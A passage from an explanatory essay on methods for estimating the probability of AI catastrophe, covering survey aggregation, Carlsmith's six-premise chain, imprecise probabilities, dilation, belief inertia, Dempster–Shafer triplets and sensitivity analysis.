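Bates thought the strongest objection concerned mixing different respondents' answers. Suppose one person gives 10% at each of six steps, for a total of one in a million, and another gives 99% at each, for a total of 94%. If each is equally likely to be right, the risk is 47%. Drawing each step's probability from either person at random lowers the mean to 2.6%. Taking the geometric mean of the odds for the two original totals gives 0.4%.

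Bates answered with a table of correlations between the survey questions. There were more correlations than chance would produce, but most involved the question about alignment. A version of the model that merged related steps also gave similar results. The critic agreed that the correlations were smaller than expected. Another commenter suggested a more direct check by multiplying each respondent's own answers together and comparing the results with the simulations.

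| Survey answers multiplied | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Each respondent's own answers | 17.3% | 2.3% |
| Answers mixed between respondents | 9.65% | 1.6% |

The two rows are not perfectly comparable because some answers are missing. Bates took the figures to show that ignoring correlation might lower the result by about half, which he thought tolerable when the uncertainty covers an order of magnitude, but that is a large error in a headline figure. Small correlations between many pairs of answers can together make a big difference to the product, so a table showing only modest correlation for each pair is not very reassuring. With each respondent's answers kept together and the arithmetic mean used, the survey gives 17.3%, close to the 18.7% that the essay was meant to correct.

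The 1.6% also depended heavily on the lowest answers. When Bates removed the lowest tenth of the estimates at a commenter's suggestion, the geometric mean rose to about 7%.

Other commenters objected that the essay tested only one structure, a chain in which every step must happen, and that chains tend to produce low totals. One suggested simulating several models and averaging their results, weighted by plausibility. Bates agreed that uncertainty about the structure mattered, said it would need a second essay, and invited people who believed in several separate routes to catastrophe to publish a model he could use. He also narrowed some of his claims to the kind of catastrophe he had modelled. His shorter version does not answer the objection, because it is still a chain.

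### The skew and the search for what separates the worlds

None of these objections removes the skew. When an assessor multiplies several very uncertain components, most of the possible values for the risk will usually be below the mean, and a minority of high values will account for much of that mean. In the worked example, a reader who sees only 5.1% might assume the possible risks are spread evenly around it.

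Bates also asked what distinguishes the low-risk worlds from the high-risk ones. He gave the example of a house with a 10% chance of catching fire each year. A builder then reveals that houses wired by one bad electrician have a 50% chance and all others have a 1% chance. The average is still 10%, but the owner now has a reason to find out who wired the house.

To look for the equivalent in AI risk, he compared the answers drawn for each question in simulated worlds with a risk below 3% and in those with a risk above 35%. The answers about incentives to build the systems were similar in both groups, but the answers about containment, meaning whether people could stop a misaligned AI from taking over, were very different. He named containment as the best early way to tell the two kinds of world apart, and thought that a 60% or better chance of it would make a low-risk world very likely. The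 essay is not entirely consistent, since its conclusion names the ease of alignment instead.

The ranking also reflects who answered the survey. Each respondent gave one number per question, so the spread measures only disagreement among respondents. The self-described experts differed most from the others on containment. They put the chance of failing to contain such a system at about three in four, while the others put it at about one in two.

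One commenter added that the survey can't distinguish a person who is certain that survival depends on a fair coin toss from a person who thinks alignment is equally likely to be very easy or very hard. Both would answer 50%, but research into the difficulty of alignment could change only the second person's estimate. An analyst should ask respondents for their own ranges, and what they think those ranges depend on, before treating the simulated worlds as real possibilities that research could tell apart.

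The same comparison applies to Carlsmith's six premises. If research showed that P5 was 0.10, the product could not exceed 4.5%, whatever values the other five took within their ranges. If it showed that P6 was 0.90, the lowest value in its range, the product could still be as high as 29%. P3 has the same range as P5, so learning that it was 0.10 would be just as informative.

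## Using intervals and sets of probabilities

To run a simulation, an analyst has to decide how likely each value within a range is. Even the seemingly neutral choice of treating every value as equally likely gives results that depend on how the analyst describes the quantity. If every probability from 0.10 to 0.70 is equally likely, the mean of P3 is 0.40. The same range can be described as "one chance in N", with N between 1.43 and 10. If every N is equally likely, the mean is 0.23, and if every value of the odds is equally likely, it is 0.51. With the other five components unchanged, the headline estimate would be 5.1%, 2.9% or 6.5%, respectively.

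The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits a general version of this argument to the philosopher Jake Chandler and mentions a real case from climate science. The time ice stays in a cloud is inversely related to the speed at which it falls, so a uniform distribution over one implies a non-uniform distribution over the other.

An interval avoids the choice because it puts no weights on the values inside it. The range for P3 has the same endpoints however the analyst describes it. But an interval has no mean or median, and an analyst who uses one can't call 0.40 more plausible than 0.70.

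### Lower and upper probabilities

The theory behind such intervals represents a belief by a set of probability functions. A probability function gives a number to every proposition under consideration, so a single function covers all six premises and every combination of them. Isaac Levi called the set a credal set. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests thinking of it as a committee in which each member has precise opinions. The lower probability of a proposition is the lowest number that any member gives it, and the upper probability is the highest. The two are linked:

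upper probability of X = 1 − lower probability of not-X.

If catastrophe by Carlsmith's route has an upper probability of 32%, avoiding it has a lower probability of 68%.

A set of probability functions can hold more information than the interval it produces. Half of the divided panel described earlier put the risk at 0.3% and the other half put it at 15.7%. A set of the two corresponding functions gives an interval of 0.3% to 15.7%, which includes 5.1% even though neither function assigns the risk that probability.

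Writers differ over what the set represents. Levi distinguished beliefs that a person can't report precisely from beliefs that remain indeterminate however clearly the person examines them, and thought the second kind was the interesting one. The statistician Peter Walley, whose 1991 book gave the field much of its vocabulary, also distinguished indeterminacy from ignorance of a correct probability, but he thought that most sets describe only part of what a person believes. The philosopher James M. Joyce held that the set should contain the probability functions compatible with the person's evidence. On Levi's and Joyce's views, a range of 0.10 to 0.70 is the assessor's belief about P3, not a guess about where a correct number lies.

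Assessors can test whether their belief is indeterminate. Someone whose credence in P3 is exactly 40% would be equally happy with a prize they win if P3 is true and a lottery ticket with a 40% chance of the same prize. If the ticket's chance rose to 41%, they would prefer the ticket. Someone with an indeterminate belief may have no preference at either 40% or 41%.

### Multiplying the ends

In the worked example, the analyst multiplies the six lower bounds to get the lowest possible product and the six upper bounds to get the highest.

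| Premises included | Lower | Upper | Upper ÷ lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 50% | 80% | 1.6 |
| P1 and P2 | 35% | 72% | 2.1 |
| P1 to P3 | 3.5% | 50.4% | 14 |
| P1 to P4 | 1.4% | 45.4% | 32 |
| P1 to P5 | 0.14% | 31.8% | 227 |
| P1 to P6 | 0.13% | 31.8% | 252 |

The ratio of the interval's upper end to its lower end grows at every step because each component multiplies it by that component's own ratio. P3 and P5 each make it seven times larger, while P6 makes it only 1.1 times larger. In percentage points, though, the interval shrinks after P3, from 47 points to 32, because both ends move towards zero. An analyst who reports only the width in points could therefore make an estimate look more precise by adding doubtful steps.

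Each end of the interval assumes that all six components are extreme in the same direction. If they were independent and every value in each range were equally likely, the chance that all six fell in the top tenth of their ranges would be one in a million. In the simulation, the middle 90% of products ran only from about 1% to 12%. But an assessor's errors often go in the same direction, so the extreme combinations are not absurd. Carlsmith's low and high values gave a spread similar to that of the full interval.

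A single very wide range can dominate the result. If an assessor declined to estimate P5 and entered 0 to 1, the final interval would be 0% to 45%. The lower end would stay at zero no matter what anyone learned about the other five premises.

### Links between components

A judgement that links two components narrows the interval only if it rules out one of the extreme combinations. Suppose P3 and P5 depend on the same unknown, so that both are low or both are high. They could still both be 0.10 or both be 0.70, so the interval stays at 0.13% to 32%. Suppose instead that they move in opposite directions, perhaps because governments take more precautions when the problem is obviously hard. If P5 always equals 0.80 minus P3, the interval shrinks to between 0.9% and 10.4%.

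An assessor can also judge several steps together. The ranges for P4 and P5 put their combined probability, given the first three premises, between 4% and 63%. If the assessor thinks it must be between 10% and 50%, the interval for the whole chain becomes 0.3% to 25%.

When there are many such judgements, a computer can find the ends of the range. *Reversible Imprecise Markov Chains* (2025) defines the lower and upper expectations of a quantity as its smallest and largest averages over the set. Linear programming, a standard method for optimising under constraints, finds the lower expectation efficiently if the set is closed (it includes its boundary) and convex (it includes every weighted average of its members). Carlsmith's chain has seven possible outcomes, because either one of the six premises is the first to fail or all six are true. A range for P3 becomes two linear constraints, since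 the probability that the first three premises hold must be at least 0.10 times and at most 0.70 times the probability that the first two hold. The judgement about P4 and P5 together can be expressed in the same way.

Much wider intervals appear when nobody has said how the steps are related. For two events with known probabilities, the limits on their joint probability, called Fréchet bounds after the mathematician Maurice Fréchet, are

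max(0, P(A) + P(B) − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(P(A), P(B)).

For *n* events, the upper limit is the smallest of the probabilities. The lower limit is their sum minus (*n* − 1), or zero if that is negative.

If Carlsmith's six figures were unconditional probabilities, the probability that P1 and P2 are both true would be between 45% and 65%. Adding P3 would reduce the lower bound to zero, and the bounds for all six premises would be 0% and 40%. The probability would be 40% if the other premises held in every case where P3 did, and zero if, for example, P3 and P5 never held together. Each of the six figures is exact, so the width of these intervals comes entirely from not knowing how the premises are related. An analyst who asks experts about each premise separately, without telling them to assume the earlier ones, gets unconditional probabilities and has the same gap in knowledge.

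### The case for imprecision

Joyce's argument begins with two coins, one fair and one of unknown bias. An assessor who gives a single probability for each treats them alike. In a 2005 paper, Joyce proposed that the probability of heads should be exactly 0.5 for the fair coin and the whole range from 0 to 1 for the other.

The precise assessor also has trouble choosing a number. Vallinder's *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* illustrates this with urns of a hundred marbles. You know that one urn holds only black and white marbles, but not how many of each, and you know nothing about the colours in another. The principle of indifference, which gives equal probability to possibilities you cannot tell apart, suggests a probability of 1/2 for drawing black from the first urn. For the second, it gives 1/2 if the possibilities are "black" and "not black", but 1/11 if they are the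 eleven basic colour terms of English. Joyce (2005) argued that even a principled way to choose between these answers would not solve the problem, because any exact number implies evidence you don't have.

Levi held that giving an exact number can be "unwarranted and arbitrary". Elga quotes this passage in *subjective probabilities should be sharp*, then argues that imprecise credences lead to bad choices. Keynes had gone further than Levi and denied, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*, that practical judgement could put a number on the probability of every argument.

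P3 is more like the second urn than like a coin. An assessor could list three ways controlling AI systems might turn out to be easy and two ways it might turn out to be hard, or the reverse, and the principle of indifference would give a different probability for each list.

However, a single probability can be justified even when the underlying chance is unknown. In a 2010 paper, Joyce imagines an urn of biased coins in which every coin has a partner with the opposite bias. A coin drawn at random could have any bias, but the urn's symmetry still justifies a probability of exactly 50% for heads. The argument for a range applies only when we lack such information, as we usually do for P3 to P5.

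Defenders of precise credences reply that such credences can already represent the difference between the two coins, since a few tosses would change the 50% for the unknown coin but not for the fair one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts this but notes that it does not justify many people's preference for betting on the fair coin. Someone who only wants to report the state of the evidence may not need to justify that preference.

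### Choosing the ends

An assessor who finds 40% arbitrary for P3 and gives a range instead still has to explain why the range starts at 0.10 rather than 0.05. The endpoints can affect the result more than the central value does. If the lower end of P3 were 0.05, the lower end of the final interval would halve, from 0.13% to 0.06%, and if P5 also started at 0.05, it would halve again. Raising the central value of P3 by the same five percentage points would only move the central estimate from 5.1% to 5.8%.

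Some probabilities are easier to exclude than others. Vallinder considers how likely it is that a friend who loves spicy food will order an extremely hot curry tonight. A probability of 0.001 seems too low and 0.9 seems too high, but no evidence shows exactly where values become unreasonable.

One response is to make the range's endpoints vague. Lyon (2017) combines two models into one and interprets the result as a model of vague credence. An assessor could, for example, let values belong to the range for P3 to different degrees, with 0.40 belonging fully, 0.15 partly and 0.02 hardly at all. The assessor would then have to defend these degrees instead of a sharp boundary.

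It is also hard to use scores to encourage experts to give honest ranges, the way forecasting tournaments encourage honest point estimates. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, forecasters expect the best score only if they report what they really believe. Such rules exist for single probabilities, but Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler (2016), in *Scoring Imprecise Credences*, use an impossibility theorem to argue that none exists for sets of probabilities.

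### When evidence widens a range

New evidence can turn an exact probability into a wide interval, an effect called dilation. Roger White made it prominent with a puzzle published in 2010. He takes a statement you know nothing about and writes either it or its negation, whichever is true, on the heads side of a fair coin and the other on the tails side. He has painted the coin so that you can't tell which side is heads. He tosses it, and it lands with the statement showing.

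Before the toss, your probability for heads was exactly 50%. Now you know that the coin landed heads if and only if the statement is true, so your probability for heads must equal your probability for the statement, which ranges from 0 to 1. The same would have happened if the negation had landed face up. White found this absurd, because seeing a sentence whose truth you know nothing about should not affect your opinion about a fair coin. He added that if you know you will end up with a range of 0 to 1 whatever you see, you should have that range already.

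Dilation can occur in ordinary testing too. Suppose half of a batch of AI models have a known fault and an assessor picks one at random, so the probability that it is faulty is exactly 50%. A new detector is correct with some probability between 30% and 90%, the same for faulty and sound models. If it reports a fault, the assessor's probability becomes 30% to 90%, and if it reports none, 10% to 70%. An assessor who put the detector's accuracy at exactly 60% would move to 60% or 40%.

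Defenders of imprecision answer that the evidence was relevant. In White's puzzle, a committee member who gives the statement 90% treats seeing it as strong evidence for heads, while a member who gives it 10% treats seeing it as strong evidence for tails. Only a member at 50% would ignore it. Each member also meets White's condition about future beliefs. The member at 90% expects their probability for heads to move to 90% or 10% with equal chance, which averages to the present 50%. The ranges after the two results look identical, but they contain different functions, because the members of each set are certain of a different result.

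In *Deference Principles for Imprecise Credences*, Molinari (2024) compares two versions of the principle that people should defer to their future selves. He argues that someone who is certain to update by conditionalisation, the standard rule, should follow the stronger version. On that view, the principle is compatible with conditionalisation, even though that rule produces dilation.

These replies make dilation consistent, but it remains inconvenient. For precise credences, a theorem by the statistician I. J. Good shows roughly that free information never has negative expected value. Dilation undermines that result to some extent, so an analyst who uses intervals can't promise that a study of P3 will narrow the range. The effect may also depend on how the analyst updates the set. *Fixed Points and Envelope Dynamics on Credal Hyperspaces* (2025) stresses that imprecise models have no single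 update rule and cites work in which alternative rules differ with respect to dilation.

### When evidence changes nothing

A very wide starting range of probabilities may never narrow, which philosophers call belief inertia. Suppose you know nothing about a coin's bias and then see 500 heads and 500 tails. Vallinder points out that if your initial set includes every probability distribution over the possible biases, your range for the probability of heads on the next toss will still run from 0 to 1.

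The reason is that some committee members are extremely stubborn. Take a member who starts out as though they had already seen *a* heads and *b* tails. After *h* heads in *n* tosses, their probability for heads on the next toss is

(*a* + *h*) / (*a* + *b* + *n*).

With *a* = 900,000 and *b* = 100,000, the estimate starts at 0.90 and falls only to 0.8996 after the thousand tosses. However much evidence arrives, the full set contains members with *a* or *b* large enough to keep their estimates near either end of the range.

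Joyce accepted this result. He argued that someone who knows nothing about the coin also does not know how tosses should change their opinion. He also described a possible way to avoid the result, by excluding members whose starting probabilities are close to 0 or 1 and members that rule out some biases entirely. Vallinder proves that these two restrictions are not enough. If the starting range is 0.10 to 0.70, then after any number of tosses, each value between 0.10 and 0.70 will still be some member's probability.

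Vallinder suggests that the set would learn if *a* and *b* had to stay within a fixed multiple of each other. But that condition limits only the probability each member starts with. Multiplying both numbers by a million would still satisfy it, and the member would then need a million times as much evidence to move by the same amount. The set will learn if there is also an upper limit on *a* + *b*, the amount of imaginary evidence a member starts with.

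Suppose an assessor starts with a range of 0.10 to 0.70 for the share of training runs that produce a deceptive system, and 20 of 100 new runs produce one. If *a* + *b* can be at most 10, the range narrows to between 0.19 and 0.25. If it can be as high as 1,000, the range narrows only to between 0.11 and 0.65. The starting range alone therefore does not determine how an assessor should respond to new results, so an assessor who gives a range for P3 should also say what findings would narrow it, and by how much.

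Vallinder's larger objection is that Joyce has no good reason to impose such a limit. If a set must include everything the evidence permits, someone with no evidence has to start from the widest possible range for almost every proposition, not just for odd coins. Excluding the stubborn members means going beyond the evidence, which is what Joyce criticised the precise assessor for doing.

Several replies to the problem of inertia accept some limit on imprecision. Walley thought that a range of 0 to 1 was a trivial model from which nobody should expect to learn, but that slightly narrower ranges could give reasonable results. Susanna Rinard denies that total imprecision is ever a legitimate state of belief. Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, argues that inertia is no problem for a large class of imprecise credences, and holds that rationality requires the ability to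 learn from relevant evidence.

Other writers change the model so that members of the set lose influence if they predicted the evidence poorly. In *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (2013), each probability function has a weight that depends partly on how probable it made the evidence. If ten of twenty tosses land heads, a function that puts the chance of heads at 0.9 assigns that sequence a probability about 27,000 times lower than a function that puts it at 0.5. If the two started with equal weights, the first would now have almost no weight. The weights do not have to sum to one, so an assessor can initially give every function full weight. *Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing* (2021) similarly adds degrees of confidence about which members model the process better.

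Both proposals again distinguish more credible values from less credible ones within the range, and they help only when assessors keep observing new outcomes. Assessors may see many training runs that bear on P3, but they have no such series for P5.

Xu (2025), in *Belief inertia and awareness-evidence commutativity*, also objects that, with inertia, what someone believes may depend on whether they thought of a possibility before or after receiving the evidence. Two assessors who know the same facts and have considered the same routes to catastrophe could then give different ranges because one of them thought of a route later. Xu finds this hard to accept, and it would be a particular problem in AI risk assessment, where people often propose new scenarios.

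### Fixing one component at a time

The final interval of 0.13% to 32% does not show which component made it wide. If P1 had the range 0.10 to 0.70 and P3 had 0.50 to 0.80, the interval would be the same. To find the source of the width, the analyst can fix one component at its central value, keep the other ranges and multiply again.

| Components fixed | Lower | Upper | Upper ÷ lower |
|---|---|---|---|
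| None | 0.13% | 31.8% | 252 |
| P6 at 0.95 | 0.13% | 30.2% | 227 |
| P3 at 0.40 | 0.50% | 18.1% | 36 |
| P3 and P5 at 0.40 | 2.0% | 10.4% | 5 |

Fixing P6 hardly changes the interval. Fixing P3 raises the lower end fourfold and cuts the upper end by more than 40%. Fixing P5 instead has the same effect because its range is the same. This comparison needs only a few multiplications and no distributions, so a reader can check it by hand.

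This assumes that research would confirm the central value. If P3 turned out to be 0.70, the interval would be 0.9% to 31.8%, almost as wide in percentage points as before, although the lower end would be seven times higher. If P3 turned out to be 0.10, the interval would be 0.13% to 4.5%. An analyst deciding whether to study P3 should look at all three results.

The ranking also depends on the ranges the assessor chose, and P6 has the narrowest range despite having the weakest evidence. Under Joyce's argument, P6 would have a much wider range. If P6 ranged from 0.50 to 1.00, the final interval would start at 0.07% and its upper end would be 454 times its lower end. Fixing P6 at 0.95 would then halve that ratio, reducing it more than fixing P1 or P2 would.

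## Separating support, counter-evidence and ignorance

A range of 0.10 to 0.70 for P3 doesn't show why it stops at 0.70. There may be evidence against P3, or the assessor may have found higher values hard to believe. Dempster–Shafer theory distinguishes these cases by dividing a total weight of one among evidence for a claim, evidence against it, and ignorance. Arthur Dempster laid its foundations in the 1960s, and Glenn Shafer developed them in a 1976 book.

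Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, applies the theory to AI catastrophe. He writes an assessment as a triplet [C, N, I], where C is certainty that a catastrophe will happen, N is certainty that it will not, and I is ignorance. The three add up to one, and they define two further quantities:

Belief = C

Plausibility = 1 − N = C + I

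Suppose you have seen three faces of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. The triplet for rolling a star is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Your Belief in a star is 1/6, because you know of only one starred face, and its Plausibility is 4/6, because up to four faces could have one. You might estimate the probability as 1/3, the share of stars among the faces you have seen.

For questions with more than two possible outcomes, the analyst assigns weights, called masses, to sets of outcomes. *Combination of Evidence in Dempster-Shafer Theory* (Sentz and Ferson, 2002) defines the Belief in a claim as the total mass of the sets that lie entirely within it, and its Plausibility as the total mass of the sets that overlap with it. Ignorance is the mass on the set of all outcomes.

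Belief and Plausibility can be treated as lower and upper probabilities, but *Using Sets of Probability Measures to Represent Uncertainty* notes that Shafer saw them as a way of representing evidence. Lohn warns that Belief and Plausibility may not bound a probability after an analyst combines conflicting sources.

### Converting between probabilities and triplets

An analyst can't recover a triplet from a probability alone. An expert who says 20% might mean [0.20, 0, 0.80], with some evidence for catastrophe and none against, or [0.20, 0.80, 0], with no ignorance. Lohn therefore recommends also asking how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen, and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

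The analyst can also allow for an unreliable expert by multiplying the first two entries by the expert's reliability and moving the rest to ignorance. At 30% reliability, [0.20, 0.80, 0] becomes [0.06, 0.24, 0.70].

Lohn converts a triplet back into a probability with C / (C + N), which leaves out the ignorance term, I. The triplet [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] then gives 25%, although almost all of it is ignorance. Splitting the ignorance equally between the two outcomes would give 0.001 + 0.498, or about 50%. Lohn's footnote gives C / (C + N) but also describes ignorance as a uniform prior of 0.5, which implies the equal split.

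Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, make this choice explicit. They use similar triplets to assess arguments that a system is safe, and add a base rate, the probability someone would give the claim without any evidence:

probability = C + base rate × I

In the example, a base rate of 0.25 gives 25% and a base rate of 0.5 gives 50%. Lohn's formula in effect derives the base rate from the available evidence, however little there is. It therefore converts [0.20, 0, 0.80] to a probability of 100%, whereas an equal split gives 60%.

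The choice affects one of Lohn's main examples, in which two groups of forecasters have the same Belief in catastrophe but probabilities 250 times apart. With an equal split, the same triplets would give probabilities of about 25% and 50%.

### Combining two experts

Lohn considers two experts with independent evidence who are 15% and 20% confident in catastrophe. If the rest is ignorance, their triplets are [0.15, 0, 0.85] and [0.20, 0, 0.80]. The combined ignorance is 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68, so Belief rises to 0.32. Neither expert has evidence against catastrophe, so Plausibility is 1.

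If the remainder is certainty of safety, the triplets are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.20, 0.80, 0], and the experts partly contradict each other. Multiplying their entries gives:

- agreement on catastrophe: 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03
- agreement on safety: 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68
- conflict: 0.15 × 0.80 + 0.85 × 0.20 = 0.29

Dempster's rule discards the conflict and divides everything else by 1 − 0.29, which gives [0.042, 0.958, 0]. Yager's rule moves the conflict to ignorance, which gives [0.03, 0.68, 0.29].

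| Treatment of the remaining 85% and 80% | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ignorance | Either | 0.32 | 1 |
| All certainty of safety | Dempster's | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| All certainty of safety | Yager's | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| Certainty of safety, but each expert only 30% reliable | Dempster's | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Certainty of safety, but each expert only 30% reliable | Yager's | 0.076 | 0.59 |

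Treating the remainder differently changes Belief by a factor of about eight or more, even though the experts' confidence in catastrophe is the same. The choice of rule matters much less when ignorance is high, because there is less conflict to allocate.

Dempster's rule gives the same 4.2% as multiplying the experts' odds, starting from a prior of 50%. Starting from a prior of 5% instead would give 46%. Someone who converts ordinary probabilities into triplets with zero ignorance and applies Dempster's rule has therefore assumed a prior of 50%, perhaps without realising it.

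Both rules also assume that the evidence is independent. Herd and colleagues define this as the underlying sources not overlapping, which is different from statistical independence between events. *Combining Belief Functions Issued from Dependent Sources* notes that Dempster himself stressed how vague independence is in practice. If ten experts all gave [0.15, 0, 0.85] after reading the same paper, either rule would still raise the combined Belief from 0.15 to 0.80.

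For experts who have read the same evidence, Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling, which here takes the geometric mean of each entry and rescales the results to add up to one. Pooling ten identical triplets this way returns the same triplet. For the two experts with 30% reliability, it gives [0.052, 0.248, 0.700], where the Belief of 0.052 lies between their individual values of 0.045 and 0.060.

### High conflict

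Discarding conflict can produce odd results. Sentz and Ferson describe an example that Lotfi Zadeh published in 1984. One doctor gives a patient a 99% chance of meningitis and a 1% chance of a brain tumour. Another gives the same patient a 99% chance of concussion and a 1% chance of a brain tumour. The tumour is the only diagnosis they share, so Dempster's rule discards everything else and gives the tumour a Belief of 1. Yager's rule gives the tumour a Belief of 0.0001 and assigns the remaining 0.9999 to ignorance.

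Dempster's answer follows from the inputs if you take them literally, because each doctor has ruled out the other's main diagnosis and the tumour is the only possibility left. But treating both doctors as perfectly reliable is unrealistic. If each is 90% reliable, the rule gives meningitis and concussion about 0.47 each and the tumour only 0.01.

*Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* objects that discounting does not fix the rule itself, and that no theory shows in advance when to trust its result. The warning is fair, but a flat contradiction between two sources is good evidence that at least one is unreliable, so some discounting is reasonable.

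AI risk estimates can raise a similar problem with only two outcomes. Suppose one expert is 99% certain of catastrophe, another is 99% certain of safety, and neither assigns any weight to ignorance. Dempster's rule gives catastrophe a Belief and a Plausibility of 0.5, the same as for heads on a coin known to be fair. Yager's rule gives a Belief of about 0.01 and a Plausibility of about 0.99, which preserves the disagreement but makes it look like a lack of evidence.

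Yager's rule can also depend on the order in which the analyst adds experts. Suppose a third expert, with the triplet [0.20, 0.80, 0], joins the original two. Combining all three at once gives a Belief of 0.006, but adding the third to the finished result for the first two gives 0.064. The second figure is higher because the earlier conflict now counts as ignorance, and the rule counts the third expert's support combined with ignorance as support. Yager's solution is to record conflict separately and move it to ignorance only at the end.

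### Triplets in a chain

Lohn assesses catastrophe as a single event, but an analyst can also give each premise a triplet. The evidence establishes the whole chain only if it establishes every premise, and it refutes the chain if it refutes any one of them. If the evidence for each premise is independent,

overall Belief = Belief₁ × Belief₂ × … × Beliefₙ

overall Plausibility = Plausibility₁ × Plausibility₂ × … × Plausibilityₙ.

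The first formula extends a definition of independence in *Quantifying knowledge with a new calculus for belief functions* (2015), under which the Belief that two claims are both true is the product of the Beliefs in each. The second formula has a precedent in accounting, where auditors multiply several component risks to estimate the chance of missing a serious error. *Audit Risk Formula with Mixed Evidence* reports that each of those risks can be read as a Plausibility.

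The next table applies the formulas to the worked example. For P1 to P5, it uses the lower end of each illustrative range as Belief and the upper end as Plausibility. P6 gets a new illustrative triplet because its evidence is the weakest of the six.

| Premise | Evidence for (Belief) | Evidence against | Ignorance | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| P2 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
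| P3 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| P4 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| P5 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| P6 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Whole chain | 0.00007 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

With P6's original range, the chain's Belief would be 0.13% and its Plausibility 32%, the same as the ends of the interval in the previous section. The new triplet cuts Belief to 0.007% but only lowers Plausibility to 30%. A single premise with almost no support can therefore bring the chain's Belief close to zero without making the catastrophe much less plausible.

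Counter-evidence builds up along the chain. No premise has more than 0.30 against it, but the chain as a whole has 0.70 against it. This is evidence only against catastrophe by Carlsmith's route.

A low Belief in catastrophe is not evidence of safety either, because long arguments for safety lose support in the same way. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines part of an argument that an AI system could not help people carry out cyberattacks. 95% confidence in its conclusion required 99.3% confidence in each of its seven components.

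The triplets also make P6 look like the most important premise, whereas it was the least important with the original ranges. If new evidence resolved all the ignorance about P6 in its favour, the chain's Belief would be 19 times higher, compared with 7 times for P3 or P5. If the evidence resolved it against P6, the chain's Plausibility would fall from 30% to 1.6%, compared with a fall to 4.3% for P3 or P5. However, the new ranking depends on the 0.05 entered for P6.

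The products are wrong if premises share evidence. Suppose the same experiments provide all the evidence on P3 and P5, and would establish both, refute both or settle neither. The Belief that both premises are true is then 0.10 instead of 0.01, and the Plausibility is 0.70 instead of 0.49. For the whole chain, Belief rises to 0.07% and Plausibility to 43%.

*Reasoning with Belief Functions* (Judea Pearl, 1990) describes a further difficulty with conditional claims. Suppose the evidence gives a Belief of 0.9 that people will lose control of AI if progress is fast, and 0.7 if it is slow. With no evidence about the pace, the Belief that they will lose control should still be at least 0.7. The usual way of encoding such rules gives 0.63, because the evidence must establish both rules to guarantee the conclusion, and 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. An analyst who split P5 into cases this way could lower its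 Belief without learning anything new.

### What Belief measures

Pearl's deeper objection is that Belief is the probability that the evidence proves a claim, whereas people making decisions usually want the probability that the claim is true. In his example, Mary has made either a ham or a turkey sandwich, and Paul will win $1,000 if Peter guesses which. Peter tosses a fair coin to choose his guess. Paul has a 50% chance of winning, but his Belief that he will win is zero, because neither heads nor tails guarantees it. If he learned which sandwich Mary had made, his Belief would rise to 1/2 whatever the answer, since one side of the coin would now guarantee a win. Someone who acted on Belief might therefore pay to find out what was in the sandwich, even though knowing wouldn't change the chance of winning.

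Pearl also denies that the gap between Plausibility and Belief measures ignorance. In his example, one of three prisoners is guilty, each with probability 1/3, and a jailer truthfully names the second as innocent. If the first is guilty, the jailer could have named either of the others, and nobody knows how he would choose. The probability that the first prisoner is guilty could therefore be anything from 0 to 1/2. Dempster's rule gives a Belief and a Plausibility of exactly 1/2, so the gap is zero even though the jailer's way of choosing is still unknown.

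Lohn quotes Pearl praising belief functions as "a rich language for describing the evidence gathered". In the next sentence, Pearl says that the available methods for combining evidence cannot use this richness.

Plausibility is also easy to misread. With no evidence, the triplet is [0, 0, 1], and both catastrophe and safety have a Plausibility of 1. Lohn suggests that "alarmingly large plausibility numbers" may motivate more aggressive policy, but Plausibility may be large only because nobody has looked for counter-evidence. Analysts should therefore always report Belief alongside Plausibility.

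Lohn acknowledges that no combination rule is always best and that different rules can give "strange and varied outcomes", which he calls an important shortcoming. Experts asked for Belief and Plausibility are still trying to quantify the unknowable, and their estimates may be less accurate than their probability estimates because analysts have had less practice with these measures. He values the method mainly for making risks easier to think about and communicate, and accepts that another tool, or ordinary probability, may prove better. His two extra questions don't depend on any combination rule, so an analyst can ask them about each premise and publish the answers alongside the probabilities.

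## Finding which components drive the result

P6 was the least important premise in the intervals and the most important in the triplets, so an analyst has to define "important" before ranking the premises. Sensitivity analysis measures how much a result changes when a component varies, or how much of the result's spread that component explains. The simplest version changes every component by the same percentage and compares the effects, but it can't rank the components of a product because each change has the same effect on the product.

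### Why equal percentage changes give a tie

If an analyst cuts P3 by 10%, from 0.40 to 0.36, Carlsmith's product also falls by 10%, from 5.1% to 4.6%. Cutting P6 by 10%, from 0.95 to 0.855, has exactly the same effect, and so does cutting any of the other four. Economists use the term elasticity for the percentage change in a result when an input changes by 1%. If R is the product and pᵢ is one of its components, the elasticity is

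(∂R/∂pᵢ) × (pᵢ/R) = (R/pᵢ) × (pᵢ/R) = 1.

The premises' elasticities remain equal if we add a term for other routes to catastrophe. If the chance of catastrophe when at least one premise is false is 1.5%, the total rises to 6.6% and the elasticity of each premise drops to 0.77.

Two similar tests do rank the components, but the ranking is misleading because it depends only on which probabilities are smallest. Adding one percentage point to P3 or P5 raises the product by 0.13 percentage points, while adding it to P6 raises it by only 0.05. P5 would stay at the top even if somebody had measured it exactly.

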